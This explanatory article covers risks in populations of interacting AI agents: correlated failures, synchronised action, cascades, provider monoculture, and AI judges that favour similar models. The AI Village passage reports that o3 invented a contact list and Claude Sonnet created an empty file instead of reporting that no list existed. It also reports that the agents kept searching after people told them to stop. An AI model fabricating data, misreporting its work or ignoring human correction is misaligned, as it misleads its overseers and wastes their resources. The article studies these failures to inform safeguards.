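# Safeguards for populations of interacting AI agents: diversity, fallback and oversight

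## What does it mean to safeguard a population of AI agents?

An AI agent is a software system that plans how to do a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, checks the result and continues, with limited direction from a person. An agent population is a group of many such systems, often with different owners, whose actions affect one another, such as the agents that set prices on a retail marketplace or those that book freight through the same few ports. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but agents that each perform acceptably alone can still cause harm together. Safeguards for the population address that harm. The main proposals are rules that make agents differ from one another, backups that take over when agents fail, ways to separate or halt agents, and bodies that oversee the whole population.

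Suppose that five food importers each use an agent to book shipping. The firms bought their agents from different vendors and gave them different instructions, but all five agents run on the same language model. In June 2026 a port authority announces that it will close a terminal for a week starting on 03-07-2026, meaning 3 July. All five agents read the date as 7 March, treat the closure as long over, and keep booking containers into the terminal. Each firm had tested its agent on its own past paperwork and found it reliable. Those tests were a sound measure of how often one agent makes a mistake, but they could not show that all five would make the same mistake at the same time. If only one importer had misread the notice, its competitors would have kept the shops stocked.

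*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ambiguous date to illustrate a different failure, in which a buyer's agent reads it as 7 March and the supplier's agent reads it as 3 July. Those two agents disagree, so somebody will notice when the coffee does not arrive. If five agents all read the date the same way, there is no disagreement to reveal a mistake.

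An agent's provider is the company that supplies its underlying model. A monoculture is a population in which most agents share a model, data, rules or settings. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of a single variety. Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job. The food trade appeared to have plenty of it, since any of the five agents could book a container. A fallback is whatever takes over when an agent fails, whether another agent, a simpler program, a person or a safe stop. An oversight body is an organisation that watches the population as a whole and has some power to act on what it sees, such as a regulator or the operator of a marketplace. The port had no such body. Each importer saw only its own bookings, and the provider had no reason to compare bookings across importers.

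In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", a general point that is old in engineering. They were writing about systems in which one organisation controls every agent, so the problem can arise even when no outsiders or rivals are involved.

### Three ways to fail together

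Correlated failure means that agents fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The cause is something the agents have in common, so they can fail together without exchanging any messages. The importers' agents failed in this way. The checks that firms build to catch errors can too. A common design has several agents answer the same question and takes the majority answer, on the assumption that agreement suggests the answer is right. If the agents share a model, a training history or a prompt, their errors coincide and the vote confirms them, which Reid and colleagues, in the 2026 report, call "false consensus". An agent that reviews another agent's work has the same weakness if both run on one model. How much a second agent helps depends on how closely its errors track those of the first. The safeguard against correlated failure is a diversity requirement,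 which is a rule or incentive that makes the members of a population differ in some stated respect, together with fallbacks that do not depend on the component that has just failed.

Synchronised action is many agents doing the same thing at the same time in response to a shared signal. It can cause trouble even when no agent makes an error. Reid and colleagues give a thought experiment about a market for insurance or household energy, in which a few sellers offer much the same service and a large number of agents shop on behalf of customers. When one seller cuts its price slightly, the agents all move their customers to it. That seller then raises its price in response to the surge in demand, and the agents all leave for the next cheapest supplier, which does the same. Each agent has found its customer the best deal available that day. More accurate agents would not solve the problem, because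 they would agree with one another sooner. Slowing the agents down does help, and the proposed safeguards are compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, and circuit breakers, which are preset rules that slow or halt activity when some measured quantity crosses a threshold. Reid and colleagues cite bank runs and stock-market crashes as precedents, not any observed case involving agents built on language models.

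A cascade is a failure that passes from one agent to others through their interactions. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of the agents, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event. o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that no list existed, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find, and each spent more than eight hours on the search before a person stopped it.

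The agents in the Village ran on models from different companies, but the false belief still spread. Mixing models therefore does not guarantee that a cascade will be stopped, though this single episode, with models now more than a year old, cannot show how often it would help. The controls that Reid and colleagues suggest for such a case act mostly on the connections between agents: labels recording who made each shared file and on what evidence, monitoring that people can read, and the power to remove an agent, which the operators eventually used on o3.

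Small errors can also build into a cascade. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, answering the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, and no single rewrite caused most of the drop. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models behind today's agents, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems, but small losses add up along a chain in the same way regardless of the model's age.

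One event can involve all three kinds. At the port, the agents all misread the date in the notice, which is a correlated failure. When the error comes to light, all five try to hire the same few trucks within a minute and drive the price up, which is synchronised action. The mistake becomes a cascade when the hauliers' agents accept the bookings and send drivers to a closed gate. A monoculture can make each stage worse because agents that share a model have the same blind spots, tend to react alike to the same news, and are less likely to catch an error that another agent passes to them. The stages still need different remedies, since a circuit breaker on truck prices would not correct the misread date.

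The distinction also affects how urgent the problem looks. Reid and colleagues talked to a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect their agents to one another on purpose; most have several agents doing separate jobs. This limits cascades for now, but it does much less to prevent correlated failure and synchronised action, which don't require a connection between agents.

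### Many components, or many responses

Ecologists' distinction between redundancy and response diversity helps explain what a diversity requirement should achieve. Redundancy is the number of components that can do the same job, while response diversity is how differently those components react to the same disturbance. Suppose an orchard has ten kinds of insect that can pollinate it, but all ten shelter in cold weather. A cold spring would then leave the blossom unpollinated. Adding one species that flies in the cold, as bumblebees do, would protect the orchard better than adding ten more that do not.

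The importers' five agents all handled ambiguous dates the same way, and a sixth agent on the same model would have done so too. A short program that rejects any date without the month spelled out would have handled them differently, although it could not book a container or do any of the agents' other work. A fallback can therefore be more useful than another agent even when it is much less capable.

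Response diversity depends on the disturbance. Two models from different companies might interpret the port's notice differently but both stop working when the data centre they share loses power. Or they might survive the power cut but both accept the same forged invoice. It therefore makes little sense to certify a population as diverse without specifying which disturbances it is supposed to withstand.

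Reid and colleagues advise firms to audit which of their agents share a base model, fine-tuning data (the extra material used to adapt a model to a task) or a style of prompt, and to consider diversifying. Such an audit is cheap and worth doing, but agents that differ in all these respects can still behave alike. Hammond and colleagues give reasons to expect that they often will: few companies can afford to train a leading model, the data those companies use overlap heavily, and models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. They also noted in early 2025 that newcomers had begun to produce strong models at lower cost. More suppliers would make it easier to buy a different model, but it may not behave differently if the newcomers learn from the same data. The only direct way to find out whether agents behave alike is to expose each one to the same disturbance and compare the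 results.

### Failures that arise from agents' goals

Much of the research on interacting agents starts instead from how the agents' goals relate. The report by Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act in compatible ways. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. A mild example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when pricing agents learn to keep prices high.

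The importers' agents fit none of the three, because they were not trying to cooperate, were not in dispute and did not conspire. Hammond and colleagues deal with failures of competence separately, under seven "risk factors" that can operate whatever the agents' goals are. They include uniformity among agents under one of these factors, network effects. Researchers who start from goals and incentives can therefore miss correlated failure altogether.

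The division does show a drawback of diversity. In one of the report's experiments, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The mismatched pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, while two copies without the fine-tuning failed twice. The experimenters built the models to clash, so the figures don't measure how often real agents would. But some jobs depend on everyone doing the same thing, and a rule that makes agents differ has to exempt those shared conventions.

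### How far one deployer can reach

A firm may know which safeguard it wants but have no way to apply it. Gradient Institute prepared a 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which funded and published it without committing the Australian government to any action. In the report, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three levels by the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents in them. The answer to the question "What model do the other agents run on?" changes from level to level.

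Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, as when an insurer runs its whole claims process on its own agents. The organisation can answer the question from its own records and, if it dislikes the answer, move some agents to another model. It can also make the agents pass information in fixed forms instead of free text, and it can shut them all down.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared setting under agreed rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. Each firm controls only its own agents. The other firms' agents probably run on the same few commercial models, but a firm cannot influence which ones they use, or even find out unless the rules require members to disclose it. A seller that changes models to be different might therefore pick the one that most of its competitors already use. Separating agents or slowing them all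 at once is up to the members jointly or whoever runs the marketplace.

In an open environment, agents meet on the public internet with no common authority over them. No agreement can oblige a stranger to disclose its model, and a firm can rarely verify what a stranger does disclose. The firm can control only its own agents, by limiting which tools they use, how much they spend, which counterparties they deal with, and how many actions they take in an hour. Reid and colleagues advise it to treat every other agent as untrusted. This may protect the firm, but it does little for the population, and no single organisation can do much more in an open environment.

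Reid and colleagues' warning about customer service suggests that an organisation can move from one level to the next without choosing to, although they write that it moves by its own choice of where to deploy. A company may build an agent to talk to human customers, control every agent in the system, and consider itself at the first level. If a customer then sends their own agent to make a complaint, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern, running on a model it may be unable to identify, even though the company has changed nothing.

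## How much protection does redundancy give when agents fail together?

Suppose an importer has three agents that can book containers, and each fails on 1 per cent of bookings. If one fails, the next takes over, so the firm loses a booking only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, that happens in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or once in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that disables all three together, such as an outage at their provider or a date format that their shared model misreads. That cause strikes in 0.1 × 0.01 of cases, or once in a thousand. The agents' separate failures coincide too rarely to change the total much, so the importer loses bookings about a thousand times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

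Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause, here a tenth. The chance of losing every component is roughly beta times the failure rate of one, however many components there are. Adding a fourth agent would therefore still leave the importer losing all of them about once in a thousand, while halving beta would reduce that to once in two thousand. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every agent. Someone also has to measure or guess beta.

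### The effective number of agents

In many populations, the outcome depends on the agents' average behaviour, and the agents do not serve as backups for one another. For example, a share price responds to the combined orders of thousands of trading agents. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, but they cancel less when the agents' errors are correlated.

Let each of N agents make errors with variance σ², which measures how widely the errors spread around their mean. Let r be the average correlation between pairs of agents, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² each and N(N − 1) covariances that average rσ², so:

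variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

A group of n independent agents would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number, which is how many independent agents would give the same averaging benefit as the actual population:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, the effective number of agents in a group of 1,000 is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. For a group of ten it is 2.7, so the other 990 agents add only 0.6. As N grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is 3.33 here.

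Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, write the same variance as a sum of two parts:

variance of the average = (1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first part but not the second, so the total cannot fall below the second part. The formula is applied only to the part of a trading agent's behaviour that does not push the price towards its true value, because agreement on the right answer does no harm.

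The effective number can mislead a firm that relies on backups. In the importer's case, the correlation between any two agents' failures is about 0.1, which gives the three agents an effective number of 2.5. If they protected bookings as well as 2.5 independent agents would, the firm would lose one booking in 100,000, but it loses one in 1,000. The firm cannot tell from an average correlation whether its agents fail in pairs or all at once, so it needs to estimate how often they all fail together.

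### Populations with a few large providers

Agents on the same model are more alike than agents on different models, so the average correlation between agents depends on each provider's share of customers. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) works out this relationship for agents that manage people's investments.

Kohli splits the variation in each agent's view of the market into a part common to every provider's model, a part peculiar to one provider's model, and a part that comes from the client's own circumstances. Let h be the client's share of the total variation, and let c be the fraction of the rest that all providers have in common. Two agents on the same provider's model then have a correlation of 1 − h, and two agents on different providers' models have a correlation of (1 − h)c. The chance that two randomly chosen agents have the same provider is the sum of the squared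 market shares, a standard measure of concentration called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or H. The average over all pairs is therefore:

r = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c)H)

For a very large population the effective number is 1/r. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and c at 0.48, with these results:

| Market | H | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Business spending on models | 0.28 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
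| Endlessly many tiny providers | 0 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

Agents acting for millions of clients would thus have views about as varied as those of two independent investors. But the inputs vary greatly in quality. The 0.66 comes from worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent. The 0.28 comes from what businesses spent on access to models in December 2025, when the leading shares were 40, 27, 21 and 12 per cent. Neither figure measures investment agents. The 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues, whose trading experiment put the variance floor at about half the variance of a single model. Kohli cites no source for h, the share due to the client.

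The result depends heavily on that last input, h. Elsewhere in the paper, Kohli varies h from 0.2 to 0.9, and the effective number for consumer chatbots ranges between 1.5 and 12, so the figure of 2.0 is an illustration rather than a measurement. Kohli also simulated 1,500 agents and recovered almost the same effective numbers, but this checks only the algebra, not the inputs.

Whatever the value of h, spreading customers across providers, from today's consumer concentration to perfect diversity, multiplies the effective number by about 1.7. Market shares affect only the variation that the models do not have in common, so the multiplier would be about 1.2 if c were 0.78, a value that Kohli uses as a stress case. All of these numbers measure how alike the agents' views are, not whether the agents also sell at the same moment, which Kohli's market simulation addresses.

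### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Agents' failures are correlated partly because the agents visibly share things, such as a provider. But programs written by people who have never met can also fail together.

Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a voter takes the majority output. The idea dates from 1978 but stayed mostly within safety-critical systems because each extra version cost about as much as the first. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have since made programs cheap to write, and that people have started experimenting with many versions again.

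Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate development does not produce independent failures. They considered all the programs that competent teams might write to a specification, and defined the difficulty of an input, d, as the fraction of those programs that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on that input with probability d². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of d², which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. If failures were independent, the chance would be only the square of the average. The variance is therefore the added chance of joint failure, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

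Suppose that a tenth of inputs are hard, that each hard input makes 10 per cent of programs fail, and that no program fails on the rest. A typical program then fails on 1 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 10,000. Instead, they fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 1,000, which is ten times the independent rate. For three programs, the rate is a hundred times the independent one. This happens even though the teams writing the programs share no components and exchange no messages. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which raises the other program's chance of failing from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

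Redundancy can still help when programs fail together. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example using an invented distribution of input difficulty, because nobody had measured a real one. In it, almost 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, the hardest inputs cause 10 per cent of programs to fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions failed about a hundredth as often as a single version. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently.

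Voting backfires on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, a program picked at random has a 60 per cent chance of failing on it, a majority vote among three has a 65 per cent chance, and a vote among very many almost always fails. As the panel grows, its overall failure rate approaches the share of inputs that most programs get wrong, which can be higher than a smaller panel's failure rate. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's cases, seven programs did better than any larger number. If most language models misread 03-07-2026 as 7 March, a larger panel of them would make an importer more confident of the wrong date.

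### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each worked from the same specification to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was admitted to the experiment. Each had a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, an earlier version of which had been through several million tests.

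Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their individual failure rates would predict about 127 such inputs if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

Programs from different universities also failed together, so the students' shared teachers do not explain the result. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe came from misunderstandings of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. By contrast, slips such as typing the wrong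 array index could be particular to one program.

Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, using programs of at most about a thousand lines, and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it. The result shows that engineers cannot take independence for granted, but the tenfold excess was measured on these 27 programs, so it should not be assumed for AI agents.

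Developers cannot always determine by testing how often their agents will fail together. To show with 95 per cent confidence that three agents all fail together less than once in a million cases, a firm would need about three million cases without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires.

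A gap in the training data can make an input hard for every model trained on that data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse several models that learn from one dataset and ask how often all of them fail on the same case. Suppose that one port notice in 1,000 uses an unusual layout. A random sample of 1,000 notices has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it, and every model trained on such a sample may misread the layout. Retraining on the same sample with a different random starting point will not help much, because the sample holds no information about the layout. A sample of 5,000 notices reduces the chance of a gap to below 1 per cent. Other errors come from chance events within training, and a second run on the same data can avoid them. A second model trained on the same data therefore gives a firm some protection against unlucky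 training but little against gaps in the data.

### When different methods do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee treated every team as a draw from the same population, so all teams found the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that two versions both fail is then the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between the two patterns. This covariance is positive if the methods tend to struggle with the same inputs. If each method tends to be strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent versions would.

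Suppose two methods each have a 10 per cent chance of failing on a tenth of inputs, the hard ones, and never fail on the rest. If the same inputs are hard for both, they fail together on one input in 1,000. If their hard inputs overlap only by chance, they fail together on one in 10,000. If their hard inputs do not overlap, they never fail together. Each method's own failure rate is the same in all three cases.

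Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the argument to hardware, where operating conditions take the place of inputs. Two identical pumps that are both more likely to fail in hot weather will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If one pump is more likely to fail in heat and the other in frost, they may fail together less often than independent pumps would.

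This is the mathematical case for response diversity, but the evidence that developers can achieve it on purpose is weaker. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats a negative covariance as the less likely outcome, but adds that without one, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst that can happen. That limit holds for methods of similar quality. If a firm pairs a good agent with a much worse one that struggles on the same inputs, it can get more joint failures than if it had paired two agents built by the good agent's method.

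Small differences between agents probably do little to prevent shared failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to programmers' working environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. If the same is true of agents, rewording a prompt will help less than adding a checker that works differently, such as the simple date-checking program from the port example. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the research in *Modeling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that diverse versions help but no agreement on how much.

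The best way to use different methods also depends on how many versions must work. Littlewood and Miller derived an optimal allocation of methods for certain systems that need only one working version, as the importer's chain of backups does. They found no comparably simple rule for systems that take a two-out-of-three vote.

### How a better shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions

The harm described so far comes from agents making errors together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions under normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than what each firm used before.

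Suppose two firms each want to hire one of the same three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm's own interviewers rank the excellent applicant first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The two firms' interviewers judge independently. An algorithm that both firms can buy is more accurate, ranking her first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and third 15 per cent.

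If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, and one of them gets the excellent applicant 85 per cent of the time. If both rely on their own interviewers, the first firm to choose hires her 60 per cent of the time. In the other 40 per cent, it hires one of the ordinary applicants, and the second firm consults a fresh list. She is first on that list 60 per cent of the time and second 20 per cent of the time, and in half of the cases where she is second, the first firm has already hired the applicant above her. The second firm therefore hires her in 70 per cent of the cases where the first firm did not, so the chance that one of them gets her is 60 per cent plus 0.4 × 70 per cent, or 88 per cent. The less accurate interviewers do better as a pair because the second firm gets an independent judgement instead of the second name on a list whose first name was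 wrong.

But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm on its own. When both use it, each has a 42.5 per cent chance of hiring her. If one firm went back to its own interviewers while the other kept the algorithm, its chance would fall to 40.5 per cent. If both went back, each would have a 44 per cent chance, but each would then gain by buying the algorithm again. A diversity requirement could in principle get them out of this trap, which they would not escape if each firm chose for itself.

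Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is on average better than the second name on the same list. The second is that the firm choosing later does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. When both hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off overall. The algorithm's advantage has to be modest. In the example, if the algorithm ranked the excellent applicant first 80 per cent of the time and second 10 per cent, the firms would have a combined 90 per cent chance of hiring that applicant, and sharing the algorithm would be the right choice.

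The losses in their worked cases are small. In one, the hires are worth about 4 per cent less when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result is 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also construct cases in which the loss is large enough to turn a gain from hiring into a net loss. Other assumptions remove the effect or reverse it. Under Plackett–Luce, a common model of ranking, the second name on a shared list is on average as good as a fresh first choice from the remaining applicants, so sharing a ranking does no harm. With 15 applicants and one pattern of errors, a firm does better using its competitor's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own.

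Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this result for simple markets and do not measure the loss in any real one. The loss would be hard to measure because no agent malfunctions and no incident prompts an investigation. An employer looking at its own records would see only that the algorithm picks better applicants than its interviewers did.

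## How often do different AI models make the same mistakes?

How often two models agree is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes, because good models agree mostly by being right. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly will both be right on 81 per cent of them even if their errors are unrelated. One alternative is to take only the questions that both models got wrong and count how often they gave the same wrong answer.

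Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used two public leaderboards, which record many models' answers to the same exam questions. On Helm, run by Stanford University, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with one right option and three wrong ones. The average pair chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The average pair matched 42.3 per cent of the time there, compared with 12.7 per cent for random picks.

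Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would probably choose the same wrong answer more often than the 33 per cent expected from random choice. The gap between 33 and 60 per cent therefore comes partly from what the models have in common and partly from the questions. In either case, a firm that relies on a second model gets the same wrong answer twice, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a port notice is ambiguous, rewriting it may help more than buying another model.

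Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predict a high match rate. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, but the match rate was 13 or 14 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The same difference in accuracy added 5 points on the Hugging Face questions.

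*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A firm that upgrades both of its agents will have fewer errors, but the two agents may share a larger fraction of those that remain. Part of this trend may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. Strong models miss few questions, so questions with a wrong answer key can make up more of their recorded errors. On those questions, two strong models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

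Goel and colleagues used a different correction for chance. They compared how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3 per cent, so the expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, their similarity is 0.137 / 0.347, or about 0.39. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that slightly favour different options do not count as disagreeing completely.

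### When the reviewer would have made the same mistake

Developers often have one model mark another's work, and avoid using the same model for both in case it favours its own answers. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model is enough to avoid this bias. They had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. The judges had no answer key and had to rely on what they knew. The researchers separately measured how similar the models were, using their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

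Every AI judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation is justified, since an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent right against Qwen2.5-7B's 41 per cent.

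Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on the leaderboards and explained how it arises. A judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong.

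A reviewing agent's own test results do not show how often it repeats another agent's mistakes. Suppose an importer's agent reads 1,000 port notices and misreads 100 of them. A second agent reads the same notices independently and raises an alarm when the two readings differ. It also misreads 100, and each notice can be misread in three ways. If the two agents' errors are unrelated, the reviewer misreads about ten of the notices that the first agent got wrong and makes the identical mistake on about three, so the firm catches the other 97 errors. Now assume, for illustration, that the reviewer misreads half of the notices that the first agent got wrong. If its mistake is identical in 60 per cent of those cases, the average match rate on Helm, it lets through 30 errors instead of three, even though it is still 90 per cent accurate.

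The judges that Goel and colleagues tested were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, well behind the models a firm would use as reviewers today. Similarity swayed the smaller judges more, which suggests that better reviewers may be less prone to this bias. But if capable models' mistakes are becoming more alike, a better reviewer may also share more blind spots with the model whose work it reviews. The experiment does not show which effect is larger for current models.

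Differences between models also helped in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on data labeled by weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two differed more, which fits their view that a weaker model's labels are most useful when it has knowledge the stronger one lacks.

### Applicants whom every firm rejects

If firms' agents make the same mistakes, they can all reject the same person. Researchers call this "outcome homogenisation". Kim and colleagues measured it with the systemic exclusion rate, which they took from Bommasani and colleagues (2022). In hiring, this rate is the share of applicants whom no firm interviews.

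Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that all had the same vacancy and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm uses the same model, 75 per cent of applicants get no interview, however many firms there are. If each firm picks applicants at random, the share falls with every firm added, reaching 0.3 per cent (0.75^20) for 20 firms. When each of the 20 firms used a model drawn at random from the set, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, roughly the share that would be left out by five or six firms picking applicants at random.

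Not all of those applicants were treated unfairly. The firms had the same vacancy, so even firms with good judgement would all reject somebody unsuited to it. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can help applicants on average, because about as many people are hired overall, and those who receive offers have more of them to choose from.

The résumé ratings also allow an estimate of the effective number. Kim and colleagues rated 450 pairs of résumé and job by hand, and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. This gives an effective number of 1.5, meaning that averaging all 20 models would reduce error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones. That estimate is probably too low, because any quirk in the human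 ratings appears as an error that all the models share, which raises the correlation. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

### Answers with no right or wrong

Much of what agents produce, such as plans, messages and product descriptions, has no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' answers are in such cases. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, repeating each request 50 times per model. A separate program converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of slim phone cases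 with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Those averages are not corrected for chance. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues call the low scores a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. To find a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. They found that 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8, which they treat as the original study's main threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two or three times as often. Some similarity therefore remains after the correction, but its size is uncertain because neither team collected human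 answers to the same requests. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett (2025) that did compare models with people, on creative tasks, and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the similarity exists but dispute how the original study describes it. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Much of the remaining variety came from five models that tended to list several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1 per cent used a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. The variety in a population's answers therefore depends partly on how its users write their prompts.

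Two agents can write almost identical emails and still make different mistakes in arithmetic, so similar wording alone does not show that models will fail together. A firm needs some way to tell whether models that write similarly also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Predicting shared failures from ordinary writing

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether differences in models' open-ended writing predict which pairs of models give the same wrong answers in exams. They studied 38 models, which form 703 pairs. Each model wrote 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. Each model also answered every question five times in ten exam benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to postgraduate science.

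They counted shared errors by comparing each of one model's five answers with each of the other's:

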